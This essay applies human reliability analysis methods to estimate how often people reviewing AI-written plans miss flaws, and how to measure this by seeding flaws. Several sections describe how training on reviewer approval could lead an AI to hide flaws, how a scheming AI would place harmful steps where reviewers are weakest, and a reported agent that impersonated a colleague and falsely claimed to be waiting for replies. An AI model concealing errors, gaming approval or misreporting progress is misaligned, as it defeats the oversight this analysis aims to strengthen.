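Suppose an online shop is moving its orders to a new database. An AI has written a 50-step migration plan, which a database engineer has to approve. Step 31 deletes a column from the orders table, with a note that nothing uses the column any more. In fact, another team's billing job reads it on the first of every month. The command is correct and the note is clear, so the reviewer can catch the flaw only by knowing about the billing job or looking for it.

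### The miss rate for one step

THERP gives the simplest estimate. The reviewer is reading a list that someone else wrote, which looks like THERP's category of a routine check with written materials, so the miss rate is 0.10.

In SPAR-H, judging whether the column is safe to delete counts as diagnosis, which has a nominal HEP of 0.01. High complexity multiplies this by 5, for a miss rate of 0.05. Suppose the reviewer has worked with databases for ten years but joined the shop last month. An analyst who rates this as low experience multiplies by another 10 and gets 0.5, while one who gives credit for the ten years stays at 0.05.

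IDHEAS-ECA gives a miss rate of about 0.0011 if the analyst considers the review routine, and 0.055 if it has unfamiliar elements. Both figures rest on the assumption that the review needs only detection and understanding.

For HEART, suppose the reviewer is somewhat short of time (*P* = 0.2, with a maximum multiplier of 11) and somewhat underestimates the risk (*P* = 0.3, with a maximum of 4). Together these conditions multiply the nominal HEP by

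$$[(11-1)\times 0.2+1]\times[(4-1)\times 0.3+1] = 3\times 1.9 = 5.7$$

The estimated miss rate is 0.017 if the analyst treats the review as working through a written procedure (type F, nominal HEP 0.003), but 0.91 if the analyst treats it as a complex task that needs real comprehension (type C, nominal HEP 0.16).

These two analysts disagree only about the type of task, but their answers differ by a factor of 53. Their uncertainty ranges don't overlap either. After the same adjustment, the upper bound for type F is 0.04 and the lower bound for type C is 0.68, so each analyst would be confident that the other was wrong. A third analyst might choose type D, a fairly simple task done rapidly, leave out the adjustment for time pressure because type D already includes it, and get 0.17.

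Type C fits step 31 best. Its estimate of 0.91 is also close to the 87% miss rate measured for people judging flawed AI plans. But this match is weak support because the two values of *P* are invented, and setting both to zero would lower the estimate to 0.16.

### From one step to the whole plan

Let *f* be the flaw rate, *m* the miss rate and *n* the number of steps. A given step is flawed and gets through with probability *fm*. If the steps are independent and every rejected step gets a sound replacement, then

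$$P(\text{at least one flaw survives}) = 1-(1-fm)^n$$

With a flaw rate of 0.02, a 50-step plan contains one flaw on average.

| Method | How the analyst describes the review | Miss rate | A flaw survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDHEAS-ECA | Routine | 0.0011 | 0.1% |
| HEART | Following a procedure | 0.017 | 2% |
| SPAR-H | Highly complex diagnosis | 0.05 | 5% |
| IDHEAS-ECA | Has unfamiliar elements | 0.055 | 5% |
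| THERP | Routine check with written materials | 0.10 | 10% |
| SPAR-H | Highly complex, low experience | 0.5 | 39% |
| HEART | Complex task | 0.91 | 60% |
| No review | | 1 | 64% |

At the low end, the chance that a flaw survives is about *nfm*, which equals the miss rate here because *nf* is 1. At the high end, the reviewer is nearly useless, reducing the chance of a bad plan from 64% to 60%.

The flaw rate matters as much as the miss rate, because only their product enters the formula. The flaw rate of 0.02 is an assumption. For comparison, the 1980 draft handbook from Sandia National Laboratories gives people who write procedures a 0.003 chance of leaving out an item they meant to include, and the same chance of making an error in each item they do include. With a combined flaw rate of about 0.006 and a miss rate of 0.10, about 3% of 50-step plans would go wrong. But those figures cover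 only slips in writing down the intended procedure, and the flaw in step 31 is in the procedure itself. Swain and Guttmann say they have no way of determining whether a procedure is appropriate.

The formula also uses the same miss rate for every flaw. Suppose instead that one flaw in five resembles step 31, with a miss rate of 0.91, and the other four are easy to see, with a miss rate of 0.10. The average miss rate is 0.26 and the chance that a flaw survives is 23%. About 70% of the surviving flaws are hidden ones like step 31, though only 20% of the original flaws were. A team that studies only the surviving flaws will therefore overestimate how many of its AI's errors are hidden.

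### An uncertain miss rate shared by every step

A designer who can't choose between the two HEART estimates of the miss rate, 0.017 and 0.91, might consider them equally likely. Their average is 0.46, which gives a 37% chance that a flaw survives. That figure is correct if a different reviewer, good or bad at random, checks each step. If one person reviews the whole plan, the miss rate is either low for all 50 steps or high for all 50, so the chance that a flaw survives is the average of 2% and 60%, which is 31%.

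The chance is a little lower with a single reviewer because a bad reviewer's misses are concentrated in the same plans. The difference is much larger over many plans. With reviewers drawn at random for each step, roughly 37 plans in 100 would contain a surviving flaw. With one reviewer throughout, the number would be about 2 or about 60, depending on whether the reviewer is good or bad, and almost certainly not close to the average of 31. Reviewing more plans doesn't average out this uncertainty, because the same reviewer checks them all.

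THERP's estimate needs a similar correction. The HEPs in the 1983 edition are medians of distributions with long upper tails. If the median of 0.10 has an error factor of 5, the mean miss rate is about 0.16. Averaging over the distribution gives about a 13% chance that a flaw survives, compared with 10% from the median alone.

### Whether the review is a tabled task

All these estimates assume that reviewing an AI's plan belongs to one of the task classes in the tables. Swain and Guttmann expected their material to work in most other industries with only minor changes. This is arguably reasonable, because checking a list for discrepancies is similar mental work whether the list concerns valves or database tables. But they also list the use of computer systems among the tasks they had not studied.

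Competent analysts' HEART estimates differ by a factor of 53, which suggests that the review as a whole doesn't belong to any one class. Dividing the review into separate tasks helps somewhat. Checking that step 12 names the same table as step 11 is close to the kind of check THERP describes, and 0.10 is at least a defensible guess for it. Deciding whether anyone still needs a column is a different task, and an analyst shouldn't use the same number for it just because the reviewer does both in one sitting.

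### What the reviewer can see and compare

Step 31 doesn't meet THERP's condition that the checker can directly observe what they are checking, because the billing job appears nowhere in the plan.

A designer can often fix this by changing the plan. For example, the designer could require the AI to attach a search for every program that reads a column before proposing to delete it. The reviewer would then see the billing job beside a note saying that nothing uses the column, and the conflict would be visible. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) recommends this kind of traceability to the underlying evidence for safety reviews that use AI. This fix works here only if the search covers the other team's code.

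THERP's checker also has a standard to check against, such as a list of which valves should be open. A reviewer of an AI's plan usually has no second document to compare it with. A reviewer who accepts step 31 based on the note that the column is unused is checking the plan against itself. Joe, the inspector in the torque wrench example, did the same when he asked the assembler what the torque was supposed to be.

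Swain and Guttmann describe a simulated accident in which a highly skilled operator ran back and forth along a control panel for several minutes, looking for a switch he had to operate quickly, because the plant's written procedure gave the wrong four-digit number for it. He remarked afterward that people tend to trust the written word. The handbook also cites an evaluation that found only 7 of 15 written procedures relevant to the Three Mile Island accident were adequate. Swain and Guttmann say that proper validation of a new procedure requires a trial or walk-through before release.

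For a database migration, a trial means running the plan on a copy of the database. This would catch many flaws that a reader would miss, but it would catch the flaw in step 31 only if the trial included the monthly billing job.

Partial standards exist for reviewing a plan. A company may require a tested backup before any deletion, and a reviewer can look in the database to see whether a table exists. A reviewer can check a plan against these much as an operator checks valves against a list, so the human reliability tables can be used for this part of the review. For the rest, reviewers may not agree on what counts as a flaw.

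### Flaws unlike those in the data

The checking tables are based on data about defects in manufactured parts and errors by plant workers. An AI makes some of the same errors, such as skipping a step or naming the wrong item, but it also makes things up. In their study of failed agent runs, Wang and colleagues use "fabrication" to mean an asserted fact or result that the agent never observed. Fabrications and wrong decisions account for most of the original faults they found.

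The miss rate depends on how a flaw looks to the reviewer. A misspelled table name is equally visible whether a person or an AI typed it, so the old data may carry over well for flaws like this. A fabricated fact is harder to spot when an AI writes it, because an AI can write a wrong step as fluently as a right one. People who are unsure often hedge, leave a gap or ask a colleague, and a reviewer can learn to look more closely at those places.

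Volume is another difference. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses Google DeepMind's argument that its AI is unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. The external reviewers found the comparison between AI systems and human employees weak in several respects. AI systems act faster and on a larger scale, their errors are more likely to share a cause, and they can produce more output than people can realistically review. The THERP tables have no entry for checking work produced at this speed and volume.

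### Flaws that no single step contains

The survival formula treats a plan as 50 separate chances for error. Suppose step 12 copies the orders to the new database and step 34 switches the shop over to it. A reviewer who checks each step separately has no reason to reject either one, but the shop loses every order that customers place between the two steps. A 50-step plan has 1,225 pairs of steps, far more than anyone will compare.

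Wang and colleagues report a case from a simulated software company. An agent had to get the location of some code from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then said for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. They say no single step was a familiar model error and the damage came from how the steps connected.

Across 95 failed runs of six systems, the original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through, long before the visible failure. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An AI annotated the runs, which were already finished, whereas a plan reviewer sees only proposed actions. Even so, the results are a reason to doubt that checking steps in isolation is enough.

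To include such flaws, let *g* be the chance that a plan contains a flaw between steps, and *c* the chance that the reviewer misses it:

$$P(\text{a flaw survives}) = 1-(1-fm)^n(1-gc)$$

If *g* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.9, THERP's estimate rises from 10% to 18%. A reviewer who caught every flaw within a step would still let 9% of plans through with a flaw between steps.

An analyst could keep the original formula by assigning each such flaw to the step where the correction belongs. Step 34 would count as wrong because it should first copy over any new orders. This way of counting is legitimate, but the miss rate for step 34 must then reflect how hard it is to remember step 12, and the tabled rate for an ordinary written check doesn't account for that.

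### Lapses and inability

A reviewer can miss the flaw in step 31 by skimming the step or by not knowing about the billing job. A tired reviewer who knows about the job might skim the step, but would see the problem at once if someone pointed to it and asked what was wrong. A reviewer who has never heard of the job wouldn't see the problem even then, despite having read the step carefully.

HRA's checking rates mainly describe the first kind of miss, a lapse. Swain and Guttmann claim to predict reliability only for people adequately trained for the task. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) recounts the psychologist James Reason's distinction between skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based errors. The second reviewer's miss is closest to the knowledge-based kind.

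Let *k* be the probability that the reviewer would recognize a flaw when looking straight at it, and *l* the probability of a lapse when the reviewer could have recognized it. Then

$$m = (1-k) + kl$$

The miss rate can't fall below 1 − *k*, however careful the reviewer is. Suppose the reviewer could recognize 30% of flaws like the one in step 31 (*k* = 0.30) and has a lapse rate of 0.10.

| Change | *k* | *l* | Miss rate |
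|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Time pressure triples lapses | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Extra care halves lapses | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.715 |
| Second, fully independent reading by someone with the same knowledge | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.703 |
| The plan lists every program that reads each column | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Most performance shaping factors in HRA, such as fatigue and time pressure, mainly affect *l*. Multiplying the whole miss rate by them, as in the HEART estimate above, exaggerates their effect when most misses come from inability. It also steers the designer toward fixes like shorter shifts, which would hardly help this reviewer, when better information would remove nearly three quarters of the misses.

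Lapse and inability can overlap. A reviewer who doesn't know who uses the column could ask around or search the code, and a careful reviewer is more likely to do so. This kind of care can raise *k* because it gives the reviewer information that reading the same page more slowly wouldn't.

### Errors that look right

The formulas so far treat flaws as accidents that occur independently of the reviewer. This assumption is less reliable when reviewers' decisions influence how the AI learns.

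Suppose a developer trains the AI to write plans that reviewers approve. Reviewers reject plans with flaws they can see, so training removes those flaws first. In the earlier mixture, one flaw in five is hidden. If training removes 90% of the visible flaws and none of the hidden ones, the flaw rate drops from 0.02 to 0.0056. But most of the remaining flaws are hidden, so the average miss rate rises from 0.26 to 0.68. The chance that a plan contains a flaw that survives review falls only from 23% to 17%. A designer who assumed that the miss rate had stayed at 0.26 would have expected 7%.

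That example involves selection but no deception. In a worse case, training could teach the AI to make some flaws less visible instead of removing them. If a quarter of the visible flaws that seem to disappear have become hidden, the flaw rate still falls by more than half, to 0.0092, but the chance of a surviving flaw rises from 23% to 30%. These proportions are invented, but they show that plans can become more dangerous even as the flaw rate falls and the approval rate rises.

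An AI's explanation of a step may not help a reviewer notice that the step is wrong. Stein describes a randomized study in which clinicians diagnosed written cases with help from an AI. Accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI also explained its advice, the drop was 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Diagnosing a patient differs from approving a plan, but both can require a person to reject a wrong answer that comes with a plausible explanation.

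The model does not apply to deliberate sabotage. Swain and Guttmann exclude malevolent behavior, because their handbook concerns people who intend to do the right thing and sometimes fail. An average miss rate is meaningful when nobody has chosen where to put the flaws. An AI trying to get a harmful step approved would put it where the reviewer was weakest, so the relevant figure would be the highest miss rate for any kind of flaw, which is 0.91 in this example. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists manipulation by model outputs among the predictable ways that human oversight fails, along with automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure.

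Treating flaws as accidents is a fair starting point for an AI that was not trained on reviewers' approval and shows no sign of working against its users. Most of the original faults in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied look like ordinary bad decisions and invented facts. The assumption needs rechecking whenever the developer changes the AI's training, even if the reviewers and the review process stay the same.

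### HRA applied to human oversight of AI

Few studies apply HRA to people who oversee AI, and those are recent. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023), an early example, considers human reliability alongside AI reliability in a risk analysis of industrial plants. Other work combines the two fields for a different purpose. For instance, Xiao and colleagues review ways to use AI within HRA and to detect operators' fatigue or overload.

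Stein's paper, from a risk assessment conference in July 2026, comes closer. It treats automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, as a problem of human and organizational reliability. Stein's key question is whether anyone will catch the AI's errors, which is a question about the miss rate. Nuclear safety reviews can take months, so reviewers face less time pressure than pilots do. But Stein expects reviewers to gradually get used to an AI that is nearly always right and lose the skills they would need to notice when it's wrong. The tables have multipliers for a person's stress or experience on a given day, but none for a skill that declines over several years because of the tool under review.

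*Report 5*, a set of notes on a personal website, examines how SPAR-H, IDHEAS-ECA and an older method, ATHEANA, apply to nuclear operators who get advice from an AI. It concludes that all three need modification. SPAR-H's dependence model, for example, can't represent an operator's response that depends on both an earlier action and the AI's recommendation. *Report 5* favors IDHEAS-ECA as a starting point because that method separates the ways that thinking can fail from the conditions that make failure likely. It also proposes new performance shaping factors, including the AI's reliability and how well the operator's trust matches that reliability.

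A companion page, *PSA Integration*, describes an event tree with four paths, depending on whether the AI is right and whether the operator follows it. The path where the AI is wrong and the operator follows it has probability *fm*, where *f* is the flaw rate and *m* is the miss rate. The path where the AI is right and the operator overrides it has probability (1 − *f*)*a*, where *a* is the false alarm rate. With a flaw rate of 0.02, a miss rate of 0.10 and a false alarm rate of 0.05, the reviewer rejects about 25 correct steps for every flawed step that gets through. THERP's checking table has no false alarm rates, so the 0.05 can't come from there.

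The notes are a useful sketch, but all their values are illustrative and provide no evidence about the actual probabilities. *Human Reliability Analysis*, another page on the site, says that no empirical error rates exist for operators working with AI advisers in nuclear settings, and calls for simulator studies to provide them. *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis* (Levine, 2025) says that HRA in general still lacks validated models and data.

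Other estimates borrow the structure of HRA without its tables. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) estimates the probability of harm once an AI has failed, given how automated the system is, and compares this with the failure probability of a safety barrier. For step 31, the probability of harm would be the miss rate multiplied by the chance that deleting the column does damage before anyone can restore it. A miss therefore matters less if the step is easy to undo. Radpour's estimate for a person paired with an AI checker also borrows from reliability engineering, but its miss rates are illustrative.

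### What the tables are still good for

According to the abstract of Swain and Guttmann's handbook, its numbers are good enough to judge the "relative merits" of different equipment layouts, procedures and working practices at one plant, and to make "gross comparisons" between plants. In the last chapter, Swain and Guttmann warn that some HEPs may be off by a factor of 10 in either direction, but argue that this much error is tolerable for some purposes.

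One such purpose is comparing ways to organize a review. For the 50-step plan, THERP's rates give an 18% chance that a flaw survives a routine check without written materials, 10% with them, and 1% if the reviewer does a hands-on check with special measurements. Even if all three miss rates are too low by a factor of three, the order stays the same and the hands-on check is still far better. A team that can make only one improvement therefore has a reason to try the migration on a copy of the database rather than write a longer checklist.

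The ranking is reliable only if the errors in the tables affect each option about equally. That may not be true of the first two options, because code inspectors did no better with a checklist. It is also not true for flaws that the better check can't detect, for example when the trial leaves out the billing job.

Analysts can also use the tables to spot optimistic claims. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of when companies can safely deploy AI agents, treats the success rate of human review as an assumption that the company declares, and then varies it. Each row of the table below covers 496 deployment policies, and a policy qualifies if the lower confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target.

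| Assumed success of human review | Policies that qualify | Average share of cases sent to a person | Highest target reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 318 | 76.3% | 0.775 |
| 0.85 | 472 | 65.1% | 0.805 |
| 0.90 | 469 | 53.0% | At least 0.850 |

The agents perform the same in every row, but raising the declared figure from 0.80 to 0.90 cuts human review by almost a third and makes higher targets reachable. A company therefore has an incentive to declare a high number. The study's range extends to 1.00, which means that human review never fails. The success rate of review isn't exactly one minus the miss rate, because a reviewer may also spoil correct work. But THERP gives a routine checker a miss rate of 0.10, and most measured rates for real checkers are higher, so a company that declares 0.95 should have to show its evidence.

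HRA can also prompt useful questions about working conditions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) advises organizations to set a maximum load for each reviewer. Above that limit, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. HEART's multiplier of 11 for shortage of time is a reason to take such limits seriously, although the exact figure is doubtful. A designer who goes through HEART's list of conditions is less likely to forget that a reviewer with 300 approvals waiting doesn't provide the same protection as one with 3.

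People may use the numbers to justify a decision they have already made. Swain and Guttmann expected some people to use their handbook to defend inadequate designs. They quote the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, who compared such a book to a surgery manual for a ship's captain, which is good for quite a lot, although some operations need a surgeon. They expected inexperienced analysts to err mostly by treating significant human errors as insignificant.

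The tables can provide a starting range before anyone has measured the reviewers, but that range can be very wide if an analyst uses only extreme assumptions. In one of Swain and Guttmann's examples, workers must restore two valves after maintenance. The chance of failure is 0.0004 when the work is scheduled, tags are used and a second operator checks it. It rises to about 0.2, nearly 500 times as high, when the work is unscheduled and there is no written procedure or checker. Swain and Guttmann caution that a best case alone will almost always make it seem that people catch every error, and that a worst case alone will make success look unreasonably unlikely.

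The 2% and 60% for the migration plan are extremes of the same sort, but the 2% has less support because it assumes the reviewer is doing procedural work on flaws visible in the text, which is false for step 31. For visible flaws, a miss rate between 0.10 and 0.50 is a reasonable first guess, since that range includes THERP's estimate and most of the rates measured for code, spreadsheets and labels. For flaws like the one in step 31, a designer should start at 0.5 or higher and lower the figure only after reviewers have shown they can find such flaws.

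## Measuring the miss rate directly

An organization can test whether its reviewers catch flaws like the one in step 31 by planting such flaws in plans and counting the misses. These planted errors are called seeded flaws. The testers know where every seeded flaw is, so they know the denominator of the miss rate, which can't be determined from a log of approvals.

Others have already called for tests like this. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends "explicit tests of reviewing power" instead of the bare claim that a human is in the loop. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information as one option. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) cautions that testing oversight empirically, unlike going through a compliance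 checklist, takes substantial expertise in running user studies.

### How many flaws to plant

Suppose a company plants 40 flaws and its reviewer misses 14. The estimated miss rate is 14/40, or 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.21 to 0.52. The interval is wide, but it excludes THERP's 0.10. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 0.10 would miss 14 or more of the 40 flaws in only about one in 50,000 such tests.

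Showing that a miss rate is low takes many more flaws. If a reviewer misses none of *n* seeded flaws, the 95% upper bound *u* is the miss rate that would still give a 5% chance of a perfect score:

$$(1-u)^n = 0.05$$

With 30 flaws, *u* is about 0.095, so even a perfect score barely shows that the reviewer is better than THERP's routine checker.

| To show a miss rate below | Flaws needed with no misses | Flaws needed with one miss |
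|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 93 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |

In these numbers, every flaw counts as a separate trial. Showing the same 4 flaws to 10 reviewers gives 40 results, but those results are poor evidence of how the reviewers would do on a fifth flaw.

The testers also have to spread the flaws thinly. People miss a larger share of flaws when flaws are rare, so a test packed with them will underestimate reviewers' miss rate. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers in the normal workload than in that session.

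Planting flaws sparsely makes the measurement slow. If 1 step in 100 is naturally flawed and the company plants one more flaw in every 200 steps, planting 40 flaws takes 8,000 steps, or 160 plans of 50 steps each. Planting 299 takes nearly 1,200 plans. Many organizations could therefore discover that their miss rate is high, but few could prove that it is below 0.01.

The test also needs some plans without seeded flaws, to measure the false alarm rate. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, uses one clean copy of each paper for this purpose and three copies with up to four planted errors each. The errors are graded as subtle, clear or blatant.

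Someone should also confirm that the seeded flaws really are flaws. *Tampered ML* (2026), which plants flaws in the designs of published machine learning experiments, has human reviewers compare the original and altered designs side by side and choose the sounder one. The reviewers learn what the flaw was only after choosing, and then judge whether it was fair and consequential. A company that seeds flaws in live plans also has to remove every one before the plan runs, including those the reviewer approved.

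### Recent tests of people who oversee AI

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the study of 36 people and a coding agent mentioned near the beginning, was a seeding experiment. Each person did six short programming tasks, and in two of them the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The defect was still in the code at the end of 43 of the 71 usable tasks that had one, or 61%. In four of those 43, the person recognized the defect but failed to fix it. In the other 39, or 55% of the 71, the person never recognized it. The 55% figure is the better comparison for a plan reviewer, who only has to notice a flaw and reject the step.

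People failed to fix the easiest defect 25% of the time and the hardest 92% of the time. If the 71 results were independent, the 95% interval around 61% would run from about 48% to 72%. But there were only six defects, and another six could easily have given a figure outside that range.

The logs also show where the checking went wrong. People went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 of those the extra work was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. In one task the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and only a test with a refund could have revealed the error. In five tasks people produced evidence that exposed the defect but didn't realize what it meant. In 34 of the 43 failures, people rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

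Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, planted errors in a research paper that described an AI agent's work, and gave eight people an hour to find them. The four who had only the paper and the code found an average of 0.25 planted errors. The four who could also question an AI "audit agent" with access to the full research record found an average of 3.5. That is fourteen times as many, but the first group found only one error in total, and finding one more would have halved the ratio.

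The planted errors misreported what the code or the logs contained, which an agent with the logs can check. The agent might help much less with a bad decision that the logs record accurately. Also, 19 of the 33 problems that the second group reported matched no planted error. Some may have been false alarms and others real mistakes in the paper, and someone would have to investigate each one to find out.

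### Updating a tabled value

A company that has planted only a few flaws can combine its results with a tabled value instead of choosing between them. In Bayesian updating, the analyst expresses the tabled value as a prior, a probability distribution for the miss rate before seeing any data, and then adjusts it. For a miss rate, the convenient choice is a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), which works as if the analyst had already seen *a* misses and *b* catches. After *x* misses in *n* seeded flaws,

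$$\text{Beta}(a,b) \rightarrow \text{Beta}(a+x,\; b+n-x), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{a+x}{a+b+n}$$

A Beta(1, 9) prior has a mean of 0.10, which matches THERP's miss rate for a routine check. After 14 misses in 40 flaws, the posterior is Beta(15, 35), with a mean of 0.30. A narrower prior with the same mean would shift less on the same data.

| Prior (mean 0.10) | Seeded flaws it is worth | After 14 misses in 40 | New mean |
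|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 9) | 10 | Beta(15, 35) | 0.30 |
| Beta(10, 90) | 100 | Beta(24, 116) | 0.17 |
| Beta(100, 900) | 1,000 | Beta(114, 926) | 0.11 |

Using the last row would treat THERP's figure as if it came from a thousand observations of this company's reviewers, when it came from judgment about nuclear plants. Even Beta(1, 9) is too confident, since its 95th percentile is 0.28 and THERP's upper bound is 0.5. A beta distribution with roughly the same mean and spread as THERP's distribution (a median of 0.10 with an error factor of 5) counts only as much as about two seeded flaws. It would give an updated miss rate of 0.34, almost the same as the raw 0.35. THERP's figure therefore matters mostly before the first test and soon after it. For example, if a reviewer catches the first five seeded flaws, the raw miss rate is zero, while Beta(1, 9) gives a more sensible 0.07.

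HRA researchers have used the same method. In *A Bayesian method for using simulator data to enhance human error probabilities*, Groth, Smith and colleagues updated SPAR-H's HEPs with results from the four crews in the US simulator study. They set *a* to 0.5, half a failure, and chose *b* so that the mean matched SPAR-H's figure.

| Task | SPAR-H's HEP | Crews that failed | Updated HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
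| Control a complicated burst tube within 40 minutes | 0.167 | 3 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Same, without the 40-minute limit | 0.167 | 1 of 4 | 0.214 |
| Respond to a total loss of feedwater | 0.001 | 0 of 4 | 0.00099 |

The prior for the burst tube carries as much weight as results from three crews, so four new results change it a good deal. The prior for the loss of feedwater carries as much weight as results from 500 crews, so even if all four crews had failed that task, the updated HEP would have been only 0.009. Groth and colleagues say the data make SPAR-H more credible where they agree with it, but four successes are compatible with any HEP up to about 0.5. They acknowledge that sparse data can hardly update a low probability with this kind of prior. Groth, Smith and Moradi (2018), in *Exploration of methods for using SACADA data to estimate HEPs*, later applied Bayesian methods to the NRC's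 much larger collection of training records.

### Using the overlap between two reviewers

Seeding can also help estimate how many real flaws remain. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) credits Mills with proposing this for software testing in 1972. Suppose a reviewer finds 26 of 40 seeded flaws, or 65%, and also finds 13 real ones. If the two kinds are equally easy to find, those 13 are about 65% of the real flaws, so there were about 20 in total and about 7 remain.

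A second reviewer can take the place of the seeded flaws. If two people review the same plans separately and find *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{\text{number both found}}$$

This is capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals by marking those they catch and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. It assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. *Right or Wrong?*, an online article about checking statistical reports, gives an example in which two people find 15 and 18 wrong numbers, 6 of them in common. The estimated total is 15 × 18 / 6, or 45, with a 95% interval from 32 to 72. Together they found 27 different errors, so about 18 remain. The first person missed 12 of the 18 errors the second person found, an estimated miss rate of about 0.67.

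Shared blind spots make *N* too low. In the mix used earlier, the miss rate is 2% for half the flaws and 60% for the rest. If there are 100 flaws, each of two reviewers finds about 69, with about 56 in common, so *N* is 85. Together they have found 82 and will conclude that 3 remain, when 18 do. They will also estimate their own miss rates at 0.19, when the true rate is 0.31. False alarms make *N* too high, because a sound step that only one reviewer flags adds to that reviewer's count but not to the overlap.

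Other estimators allow for some flaws being harder to find than others. One raises the estimated total in the statistical report from 45 to 64, but its interval runs from 39 to 139. No estimator can count flaws that nobody has a chance of finding. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, made by deleting something from a paper, and comparing the systems' lists could not have revealed them.

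People and AI can also share blind spots. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI read the mammograms first and a person read them second. The person missed 45 cancers, and the AI had also missed 32 of those.

Briand and colleagues tested the estimators on requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects, which software professionals at NASA had inspected separately. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the methods met the researchers' standard, which was a typical error within 20% and no extreme overestimates. With three inspectors, the best method's estimates were typically 27% too low. For four or more, Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife, an estimator that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

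A poor estimate can still lead to the right decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, give the example of a team that finds 20 of 30 defects and repeats any inspection that finds less than 57%. If the estimated total is 24, which is 20% too low, the team will think it found 83% of the defects when it found 67%. Both figures are above 57%, so the team is right to move on. With a threshold of 70%, though, the same error would have led the team to accept a document that needed another inspection. In their simulations, Chapman's small-sample version of the formula worked best for two inspectors, and using it to decide whether to repeat an inspection was better than never repeating one.

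Two reviewers are enough for a rough warning that flaws remain. If they find mostly different flaws, many more probably remain. If they find mostly the same ones, they may have found nearly everything, or they may share a blind spot. Seeding a few flaws that are harder to find would help to tell which.

### Are seeded flaws too easy?

Musa and colleagues objected to Mills's method in 1984 because seeded defects are much easier to find than natural ones. The objection may be stronger for work done by AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents are likely to make errors that don't resemble human ones, whereas a person who invents flaws for a test will tend to invent the kind people make.

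One remedy is to replant real flaws. The documents that Briand and colleagues used contained defects that the documents' writers had actually made, some of which were found only in later stages of development. A company can save flaws from its own AI's past plans, or ask the AI to write flawed versions of good plans. Saved flaws are still a biased sample, because they include only those that somebody found.

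If seeded flaws are easier to catch than real ones, the test underestimates the miss rate, so a bad score is more trustworthy than a good one. A reviewer who misses 35% of the seeded flaws will miss more of the real ones, while a reviewer who catches every seeded flaw might still miss most of the real ones. The test can also overestimate the miss rate if testers hide the flaws unusually well, as Dissanayake and colleagues did by making theirs pass the automatic checks. Reporting a separate miss rate for each kind of flaw partly corrects for these biases, because the company can then weight each rate by how often that kind occurs in its AI's plans.

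### When reviewers suspect a test

Between the two halves of their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. One participant had begun to suspect "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but people who know they are being tested probably do better than they would on an ordinary day.

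An organization can avoid this by running the test permanently. If reviewers know that any plan might contain a seeded flaw, but not which ones do, the extra alertness becomes part of the normal job and the measured rate applies to normal work. But the alertness may fade between seeded flaws. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had done a task with correct code in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

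### When the miss rate changes

A measured miss rate is specific to the reviewers, AI and workload measured. In the same experiment, beginners failed to fix 83% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 43%, so replacing one reviewer with another could roughly halve or double the rate. A new version of the AI may introduce different flaws.

Retesting after each change is expensive, but the company can keep its old data and give them less weight. Suppose the AI changes after the estimate of the reviewer's miss rate has reached Beta(15, 35). Halving both numbers gives Beta(7.5, 17.5), which has the same mean of 0.30 but carries the weight of 25 flaws instead of 50. If the reviewer then misses 12 of 20 new seeded flaws, the estimate rises to 0.43, compared with 0.39 if the old data had kept their full weight. The company has to judge how much to discount the old data, which may be worth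 very little after a major change.

### Flaws that nobody thought to plant

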